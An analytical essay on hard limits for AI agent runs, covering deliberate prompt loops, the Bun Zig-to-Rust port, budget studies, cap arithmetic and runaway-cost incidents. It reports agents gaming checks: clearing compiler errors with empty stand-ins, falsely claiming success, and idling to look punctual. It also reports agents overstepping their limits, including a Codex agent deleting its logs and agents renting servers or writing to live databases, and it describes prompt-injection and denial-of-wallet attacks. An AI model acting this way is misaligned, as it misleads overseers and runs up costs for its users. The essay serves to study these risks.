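An agent with a loop detector still needs a hard limit, but developers disagree about how tight it should be. Some deliberately restart an agent on the same prompt in an endless loop, or let dozens of agents work for days, and think tight limits throw away good work. Others consider any unattended run without a tight limit a fault.

### Endless loops on purpose

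The best-known deliberate loop is the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, named after a dim but persistent character in *The Simpsons*. Future AGI, a software company, traces it to a post that the developer Geoffrey Huntley published on July 14, 2025. One line of shell script gives a coding agent a prompt file, waits for the agent to finish and repeats, with no exit condition. Under Hou and colleagues' definition, the program is faulty even though the loop is intentional.

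Huntley defends the loop by arguing that predictable failures are useful. *The Ralph Wiggum Technique* gives the motto as "better to fail predictably than succeed unpredictably". The developer learns from each failure what to change in the prompt, and Huntley trusts in "eventual consistency", a database term for copies that disagree for a while but end up the same. On this view, a cap that allows only a few bad passes ends the loop before the corrections can work.

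Each pass also starts with a fresh context, and the agent learns from the files what earlier passes did. Huntley discusses this in *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* as a way to avoid compaction. Each pass also rereads a shorter context, which saves money, as splitting a task among subagents can.

*i ran Claude in a loop for three months* describes how Huntley used such a loop to make Cursed, a programming language whose keywords are Gen Z slang. The compiler works, but the editor extensions are half finished and parts of the standard library are incomplete. The prompt let Claude add anything, so the task had no end point and only Huntley could decide when to stop. Huntley recommends that people with compiler experience steer such loops through their prompts instead of leaving Claude unattended. Piper Street Software's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop Isn’t a Strategy* puts the reported cost at about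 $14,000 and criticizes the technique as "just more attempts".

Even supporters have found that the loop can run too long. Dex (2026) reports in *A Brief History of Ralph* that Huntley calls this "overbaking", and that the agent starts adding odd features such as post-quantum cryptography. Dex once left a loop tidying a company's web code for six hours, then stopped it after seeing that the agent claimed to have finished. Colleagues liked the result, but it soon conflicted with other changes to the code and nobody merged it. Dex now caps such loops at a single pass each night.

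Anthropic turned the technique into a plugin for Claude Code, with 196,527 installs listed on its page, *Ralph Loop*. According to that page, the plugin resends the prompt whenever the agent tries to stop, until the agent outputs an agreed phrase or reaches a maximum number of passes, which is 10 in the example. *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, which contains the plugin's instructions, tells users to rely on the maximum as their "primary safety mechanism". One reason is that the plugin recognizes only one exact phrase, so an agent that finds the task impossible can't end the loop by reporting that it is blocked. It must either falsely claim success or continue to the limit.

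Some loops let the agent decide when to stop. *RepoMirror* (2026) describes a hackathon project that ported six codebases overnight, making about 1,100 commits at a cost of roughly $800. Its agents stopped themselves when they got stuck, which worked that night but isn't an effective limit.

### Eleven days on one program

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger case, in which agents translated 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. The code was for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account is not independent.

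The agents ran in about 50 looped workflows, with up to 64 agents at once. The workflows went through 1,448 files to translate, then about 16,000 compiler errors, then failing tests. For each item, one agent made a change, two looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. The project took so long because it had so many of these small jobs. A step cap on each agent would probably have done little harm, but a low budget for the whole project would have ruined it. None of the code worked when the agents first finished writing it, so a limit that ended the project then would have left Sumner with nothing usable.

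The lists did not guarantee that the work would end. An attempt to untangle dependencies revealed most of the compiler errors, and platforms that had passed every test later failed some again. Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and had Claude rewrite the loops when they went wrong. At different points, agents were undoing one another's work with version-control commands and clearing compiler errors by replacing the functions with empty stand-ins.

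The port ended when every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner then confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand and merged the code. Nineteen known faults surfaced later. This is good evidence that a long, expensive run can be worth the money when an expert supervises it and an existing test suite defines success, but it gives little support for leaving agents unsupervised without a cap.

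### What larger budgets buy

If tight caps discard much good work, agents with larger budgets should succeed noticeably more often. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. The agent had a search tool and a page-reading tool, each with its own cap on calls. In one version, the host also showed the agent its remaining budget after every call.

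| Cap on calls to each tool | Told remaining budget | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the cap from 10 to 100 nearly doubled the cost and improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Most of the gain came between 30 and 100, where the average number of searches hardly changed, so some of it may be chance. Telling the agent its remaining budget improved accuracy as much as the tenfold increase did. With the cap at 100, doing so raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Liu and colleagues explain that uninformed agents often give up or settle for an answer while they still have plenty of calls left. A higher cap can't help in those cases. However,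 these 2025 models failed most of the questions, and newer ones may make better use of long runs.

Newer models differ greatly in how they use time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on 222 tasks, telling them how long to work on each, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable only about twice as long. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, except on open-ended work that it could always improve.

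In 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, Astra appeared to finish and then explicitly slept, so some of its punctuality came from idling. Fable overran the shortest time requests in 79% of cases, so telling an agent how long to work doesn't replace a timeout. Only 41 of nearly 2,000 runs reached a hidden cutoff set at twice the longest time requested for the task, which suggests that a generous timeout would interrupt few useful runs.

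An agent might also judge for itself when continuing is pointless. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying recorded runs to the models that had produced them. At each step, the model had to estimate how much more budget it needed or declare the task impossible. Across all 20 combinations of five models and four kinds of task, the estimates were more often too low than too high. In runs that went on to fail, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used, and they recognized failure only in the last fifth.

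Late warnings still have some value. A rule that ends a run when the model labels the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. In Li and colleagues' coding runs, where failed runs accounted for 32% of spending, the same savings would cut the total bill by roughly 9% to 20%. That reduction justifies the lost successes when tasks are cheap and easy for a user to repeat, but not when each success is worth hundreds of dollars.

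### How long successful runs last

Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones, which seems to support tight caps. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found them 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the coding agent and the benchmark. Some failed runs ended at about the median length and others went on much longer, so a cap would save money mainly on the longer ones.

The comparison is misleading, though, because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when the paper controlled for difficulty by comparing different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Successful agents tended to read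 more code before editing and to spend more of the run checking their work. A strict limit may therefore stop an agent before it finishes checking.

This means that a long run isn't a reliable sign of a bad one. It doesn't prove that extra steps cause success, since better agents may simply work more thoroughly. The 55 of 500 tasks (11%) that no agent solved took 12.4% of the computation, only slightly more than their share.

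Benchmark figures also can't show how many runs would have succeeded if they had not been cut off by a step limit. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) notes that the research agent RepairAgent stops at 40 steps and that OpenHands allows up to 100. A run that would have succeeded at step 150 counts as a failure under either limit.

### Setting a cap

A common way to set a cap is to record the lengths of successful runs and choose a high percentile, such as the 95th, which is the length that 95% of the runs do not exceed. Suppose a company has 1,000 successful runs, made up of 900 lookups that took 4 to 20 steps and 100 software repairs that took 40 to 300. Nine of the lookups took more than 18 steps. Half of the repairs took more than 100 steps, ten more than 220 and one more than 280.

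The 95th percentile of run length across all 1,000 runs is 100 steps, and the 99th is 220. An attacker or an accident could stretch even the shortest normal run of a given kind to the cap, so the largest possible amplification factor is the cap divided by that run's length.

| Cap | Good lookups lost | Good repairs lost | Largest amplification, lookups | Largest amplification, repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
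| 100 steps for every task (95th percentile) | 0 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 220 steps for every task (99th percentile) | 0 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 18 for lookups, 280 for repairs (99th percentile of each) | 9 of 900 | 1 of 100 | 4.5 | 7 |

The first cap stops 5% of good runs, including half of the repairs, and still lets a lookup run to 25 times its normal length. The two separate caps stop ten good runs in total, the same as the single cap of 220, but reduce the worst lookup from 55 times its normal length to 4.5. The difference in tokens is greater. If the context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 500 per step, a lookup reads 23,000 input tokens in its normal 4 steps. It reads 13.1 million in 220 steps, or 572 times as many, and 166,500 in 18 steps, about 7 times as many.

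Run lengths vary widely between tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 steps for software repair, 33 for terminal tasks and 10 for biological data analysis, with some runs reaching 200. LangGraph's former default limit, which allowed a simple agent 12 model calls, would have interrupted most of the ordinary software repairs in a collection like this.

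Separate caps require the host to classify the task before the run begins. It should use only the user's request to do this, because text that the agent reads later could be written to trigger a higher cap. Estimating the percentiles also takes a lot of data, since with 100 repairs the 99th percentile depends on the one or two longest. If the recorded runs were capped, the data will be missing any that would have succeeded after the cutoff, so the new cap will be too low.

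A percentile also doesn't account for what a success is worth. Suppose that 150 other repairs, which will never succeed, are still running at step 100. Raising the cap from 100 to 220 lets 40 more repairs succeed. Up to 200 runs then take as many as 120 extra steps each, or 24,000 in total, which is at most 600 steps per additional success. At five cents a step, that is at most $30. A company that would otherwise pay an engineer for an afternoon should raise the cap, while someone running a hobby project might not. Much of the disagreement about tight caps may come from people assuming different figures in this calculation.

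### Pausing, saving and renewing

A cap does less harm if the host pauses the run and asks a person whether to continue. But an overnight run that pauses at 1 a.m. may wait eight hours for an answer, and someone who has to approve every 20 steps will soon approve without looking. The person also needs something to judge by, such as a list of what has changed since the last approval, because the agent's own estimate of the remaining work is likely to be too low. Files or bookings may also change during a long pause.

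An agent that saves its progress loses less work when a limit stops it. In a Ralph loop, the work is in files, so stopping between passes loses almost nothing. The Bun agents saved their work in 6,502 changes over the 11 days. If an agent saves a usable result every 20 steps, a cap can destroy at most 20 steps of work, which removes most of the reason to avoid tight caps.

Not every task can be divided this way. A half-finished search for one fact may have nothing worth saving. Each new run must also reread the files and notes, and it inherits any mistakes in them. Dex once had one loop write specifications and another build software from them, but didn't read the specifications or the code. Both turned out to be badly wrong.

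The third compromise is to renew the budget only when the host can verify progress. For example, a repair agent might start with 50 steps and get a fresh 50 whenever the number of failing tests reaches a new low. If 40 tests fail at the start, the budget can renew at most 40 times, so the run must end within 41 × 50 = 2,050 steps. The rule has to require a new low, not just an improvement, or an agent could break a test and fix it again forever. The host must also prevent the agent from deleting tests and exclude any tests the agent adds from the count.

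GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, uses a similar rule in a loop that translates a data-analysis library into TypeScript. No test that already passes may fail again. A companion loop tries to make the new library faster and measures the ratio of its running time to the original's. Each renewal should require a minimum improvement in this ratio, because an agent could otherwise earn unlimited renewals with ever smaller gains. If the ratio starts at 3 and must fall by at least 0.05 each time, the agent can earn at most 60 renewals. Timings also vary by chance, so the host has to repeat them, which costs money too.

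Renewing a run's limit when it makes verified progress would suit many repairs, but it can end work early if results have to get worse before they improve. A rule that counted passing tests would have ended the Bun port before the program could run any. Sumner measured progress first by translated files, then by compiler errors, and then by tests, and somebody had to decide when to switch. Agents can also satisfy a measure without doing the work, as they did with the empty stand-ins. The reviewing agents helped to stop that, but they needed extra model calls for every change.

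The strict budgets in Bounded Autonomy did little harm to normal tasks, but those were short customer-service jobs, so the result is weak evidence about work that takes days.

### Data that would settle the dispute

The missing evidence is a record of how long agents run in everyday use and how much of each run is useful. For each run, a company would need to log the last step that contributed to the final result, any steps after it, what ended the run and whether the user kept the result. A run that made its last useful change at step 60 and stopped at step 200 would have 140 wasted steps, even if it succeeded. Waste is harder to judge in exploratory work. Dex writes that Huntley's loop built Cursed first in C, then in Rust and then in Zig. The two abandoned versions could count as waste or as preparation.

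Logs alone would have the same gap as the benchmarks, because they don't show what a stopped run would have done next. To find out, a company could give a random sample of similar tasks a much higher cap, then compare how many results users keep and what the runs cost. If the extra successes came almost entirely from a few recognizable kinds of task, tight caps on other tasks would do little harm. If they were spread across all kinds, even a carefully chosen cap would lose good work, and pausing runs or saving their progress would be worthwhile.

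## Whether accident or attack is the greater danger

A cap limits the cost of a runaway agent whatever the cause, but the cause affects what else a company should do. If most runaway agents are accidents, the company should focus on limits and error handling. If outsiders cause them, it also has to vet the tools its agents use and the text they read. Security researchers tend to worry about outsiders, while many people who run agents regard loops as ordinary failures.

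### Denial of service and denial of wallet

Security researchers classify a deliberately induced loop by what it damages. In denial of service, the extra work slows or blocks a service for other users. In denial of wallet, the attacker runs up the owner's bill while the service keeps working normally. Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows* relays an example from an analysis by Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint. An attacker takes over a blog post that a research agent is likely to read and adds hundreds of fake related articles that link to still more pages. No single request looks malicious, and following links is part of the research the user asked for.

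The same article states that only one of Singh's five cost patterns requires an attacker. The blog example fits badly with that because it begins with an attacker, though an agent could also get lost in pages that aren't malicious. Prompt Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, lists things an attacker might push an agent to do, such as retrying a failing tool indefinitely or delegating the same work to several agents. Agents also do these things without an attacker, and the bill may look the same. Deloitte treats such behavior in banking as an operating risk called "unbounded execution" and gives the example of a portfolio agent that loops through thousands of scenarios every few seconds.

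The cause still matters, because an attacker can repeat on purpose what a fault does only occasionally. Suppose each run of a public help agent normally costs 5 cents and has a budget of $2. If a fault makes 1 run in 100 use its whole budget, 10,000 runs cost $695 instead of $500. If an attacker sends 10,000 requests that each use the whole budget, they cost $20,000. The budget per run holds in both cases, but only a limit per user or per day would contain the attack.

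A hard limit can also turn a denial-of-wallet attack into a denial of service, as it did in the Bounded Autonomy tests without a recovery pool. Stopping the work is usually acceptable after an accident, but it may serve an attacker's purpose, so limits alone protect less well against attacks than against accidents.

### Four large bills

The table shows two accidents and two thefts. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the accounting agent. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (InfoQ, 2026) covers the network scan and the small agency, and *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) covers the resale service.

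| Case | Trigger | Duration | Cost | Missing limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | A tool failed on a corrupted null value | Under an hour | About $50,000 | Cap on calls or spending | Not reported |
| Network scan | The agent rented oversized servers and repeated the order | About a day | $6,531, later $1,894 | Cap on rented servers | The operator saw the card charge and shut the agent down |
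| Small agency | Thieves took access keys from a server | One day | $14,000 | Restriction to the one cheap model it needed | Not reported |
| Resale service | A thief supplied stolen keys | Under 8 hours | Nearly $1 million | Spending cap on the keys | Not reported |

Churchill attributes the accounting case to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultants. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same report. The agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in the ledger of a global financial company that Churchill does not name. When the formatting tool failed, the agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the billing databases.

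Those figures imply more than four calls per second, at about $3.33 each. An agent that waits for every reply could hardly make such expensive calls that quickly, so many of them probably ran at the same time or went to paid services other than a model. A cap on the agent's steps might therefore have left much of the spending unchecked. If the host had counted paid calls and capped them at 200, the bill would have been no more than about $670 at the average price.

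Adversarial testing might well have caught this fault, since a tester could have made the formatting tool fail every time and found the loop. Churchill argues that it would not have, because no adversary was involved, but that seems too strong. An outsider who could get a damaged record into the ledger might also have triggered the loop deliberately, so the same missing limit exposed the company to both accident and attack.

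### Whether the network scan was a loop

The network scan was only partly a loop. The operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent then applied its deployment template repeatedly, creating another set of servers and related services each time.

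The repeated deployment was a loop, and a cap on deployments would have stopped it. But even if the agent had stopped after the first deployment, the five rented servers would have kept adding to the bill until somebody turned them off. Kelly, who writes for the software company Waxell, points out that a limit on model calls would not have counted these charges, because they were for servers. An agent that can rent equipment needs a limit on what it rents as well as on how long it runs.

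Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, describes how outsiders on the network also tried to waste the agent's paid traffic and trap it in tarpits, websites that generate endless pages to occupy automated visitors. Of these incidents, this comes closest to a deliberately induced loop. InfoQ nevertheless attributes the bill to the oversized servers and repeated deployment, which were the agent's own doing.

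In another apparent accident, a Codex agent turned one prompt into 826 child tasks at an estimated cost of $78,000 and deleted most of its logs, according to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026).

Billing alerts came too late in the cases InfoQ describes. AWS's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, and its budget controls rely on the same data. AWS's activity log records a server order or a model call within minutes, so a company that watches the log can catch an agent renting servers in a loop long before the charges appear.

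### Stolen access

The largest confirmed malicious bills come from theft that did not require a loop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who break into a company's cloud account and use its AI models at the company's expense. Markovic reports that Mandiant responded to several such cases in 2026, with charges above $100,000 in a single day and bills of up to $1 million before the attackers lost access.

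Much of this access goes to resale services. One of them, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A thief who supplied Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or more than 17 per second, at nearly $2 per call.

The thieves call the models directly, so a step cap or loop detector in the victim's own agents has no effect on them. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several cases the victim had never turned on the AI services. One attacker created and quickly deleted accounts while watching the provider's billing page to measure the victim's costs. The main protections against this kind of theft are guarding keys, restricting which models each key can use and setting spending caps at the provider.

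A report on unbounded consumption quoted by SC Media concludes, "The threat is here today." The thefts support this conclusion for AI bills in general, but they are not evidence that outsiders are trapping agents in loops. None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of this happening outside a laboratory.

The most likely reason is that an attacker who traps an agent in a loop has nothing to sell, unlike one who steals a key and can resell the model calls. The loop only makes the victim pay for useless work, which leaves motives such as extortion, sabotage, a grudge or, as on DN42, amusement.

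Attackers already have the means to induce loops. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal found malicious skills for the assistant OpenClaw that contained backdoors and programs for stealing information, according to Mandiant. Another group of attackers used prompt injection against AI coding assistants as part of attacks that stole passwords and keys for AI services. Either method could also plant text that keeps an agent running, so attackers' goals probably explain the shortage of induced loops better than a lack of ability does.

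### Why the public record may mislead

Companies rarely publish their failures, and the published accounts are a skewed sample. Security consultants mostly hear from companies that suspect a break-in, while an accidental loop is more likely to be known only to the engineers who caused it or the department that pays the bill. Mandiant's cases should therefore overrepresent attacks, which makes it more telling that its runaway agent was an accident.

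Successful attacks may also go unnoticed, especially if the agent still gives the correct answer, as it usually did with the altered tools that Zhou and colleagues tested. Modest attacks are even harder to notice. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 runs a month at 20 cents each, and planted text affects 5% of them. If it multiplies the cost of those runs by 3.93, the average increase in tokens that Xu and colleagues measured, the monthly bill rises from $20,000 to $22,930. The company could easily attribute that to more users or harder tasks. Small accidents can go unnoticed for the same reason, so the published cases, which are of spectacular failures, are little help in estimating the total cost of ordinary ones.

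Stories about accidents also spread with little checking. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* describes two agents, an Analyzer and a Verifier, that kept sending each other requests for 11 days. However, its cost figures cover four weeks and add up to $25,658, not the $47,000 in the title. The account is too inconsistent to count as evidence of such an exchange, although one is quite possible.

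Other large bills were not caused by loops. Chelliah's *Your AI Assistant Just Bought a $30,000 Cloud Subscription* mentions a $30,000 bill that a cost alert had missed and a $38,000 bill caused by a caching failure. A caching failure raises the price of each step without adding more steps. In the earlier example of a 100-step run, losing the cache would multiply the cost of input by 8.5. Fortune (2026) interviewed a chief executive whose agent had spent $1,000 in one weekend, but that seems to have been ordinary overspending.

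Even the well-documented DN42 case has been misreported. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) identifies Lan Tian as the agent's operator, but Lan Tian's own post describes the operator as someone else. The same article cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which most companies running agents had at least one agent-related incident in the previous year, more than a third of them with direct financial loss. "Agent-related" could include anything from a leaked file to a wrong order, so the survey doesn't show how many incidents were loops.

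Accidents currently seem to cause more runaway loops than attacks do, because every large loop with a credible account began as an accident. There are only a handful of such cases, though, and this could change quickly if attackers found a way to profit from loops.

### How official lists classify the problem

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers runaway costs under "unbounded consumption". OWASP (2026) released a new list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models in September, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists unbounded consumption sixth. It was tenth in the 2025 edition.

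The rank does not measure how often the problem occurs. Prompt injection still ranks first even though few cases are known, as *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) states in its title. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency, the category for systems with more power than their task requires, rose from sixth to third. The accounting agent and the network scan also fit that category, since one could write to live databases and the other could rent any server.

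OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, has no dedicated category for endless loops. The closest categories are tool misuse, which covers an agent's harmful use of tools it is allowed to call, and cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through connected agents.

The nonprofit research organization MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalog of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It includes denial of service and "cost harvesting", which is sending useless or expensive requests to increase the victim's costs. ATLAS covers only what attackers do, so it leaves out accidental loops. A company that planned its defenses from ATLAS alone would overlook the kind of failure that cost the financial company $50,000.

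MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies faults in software, regardless of who triggers them. CWE-835 is a loop whose exit condition can't be reached, and CWE-674 is recursion without proper control. Many agent loops fit CWE-835 poorly. The Bisheng wrapper, for example, exits whenever the model answers, but nothing guarantees that the model will answer. CWE-834, excessive iteration, fits better because it covers any loop without a sufficient limit on the number of passes. For agents that start other agents, CWE-674 is the closer match, although its usual example is a program that fills its stack.

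### Who pays

The account holder gets the bill first, whether the cause is a fault or a theft. AWS cut the DN42 operator's bill by 71%, but InfoQ reports that the reduction was negotiated, so other customers can't count on one. Cross reports that the operator had also asked the DN42 community for donations. The thefts Markovic reported also left the victims with the charges.

If providers refunded charges caused by attacks but not those caused by accidents, customers would need evidence of the cause, and some would have a reason to blame an attacker. These cases don't establish such a rule. Without a dependable right to a refund, a company has good reason to set a hard limit before it knows which danger is greater.

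### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be incident reports that record which text or tool first led the agent to continue, who wrote it, how long the run lasted, how much it cost compared with a normal run, which limits were in place and what finally stopped it. The reports would also have to separate model charges from other charges, or cases like the network scan would distort the totals.

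Current reporting rules won't necessarily produce this record. Reporting duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act began on September 11, 2026, and cover actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in products. Constantin describes them as "aimed elsewhere" than the risk of agents with too much power. A company whose own agent looped over a damaged record might therefore have nothing to report.

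A log alone is also not enough to establish the cause. An investigator could restart a saved run from just before the loop, several times with the suspect text and several times without it, because agents' choices vary. If the agent stopped normally only when the text was absent, the text caused the loop. The investigator would still have to find out whether someone wrote the text to cause a loop, since a genuine error message can also cause one.

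A provider or a large company could apply this test to a random sample of runs that reached a hard limit, instead of relying on the cases that victims choose to publish. If 300 such runs included no attacks, attacks would make up less than 1% of runaway runs, with 95% confidence. Even at 1%, attacks would cause about half of the total financial loss if each cost 100 times as much as an accident.
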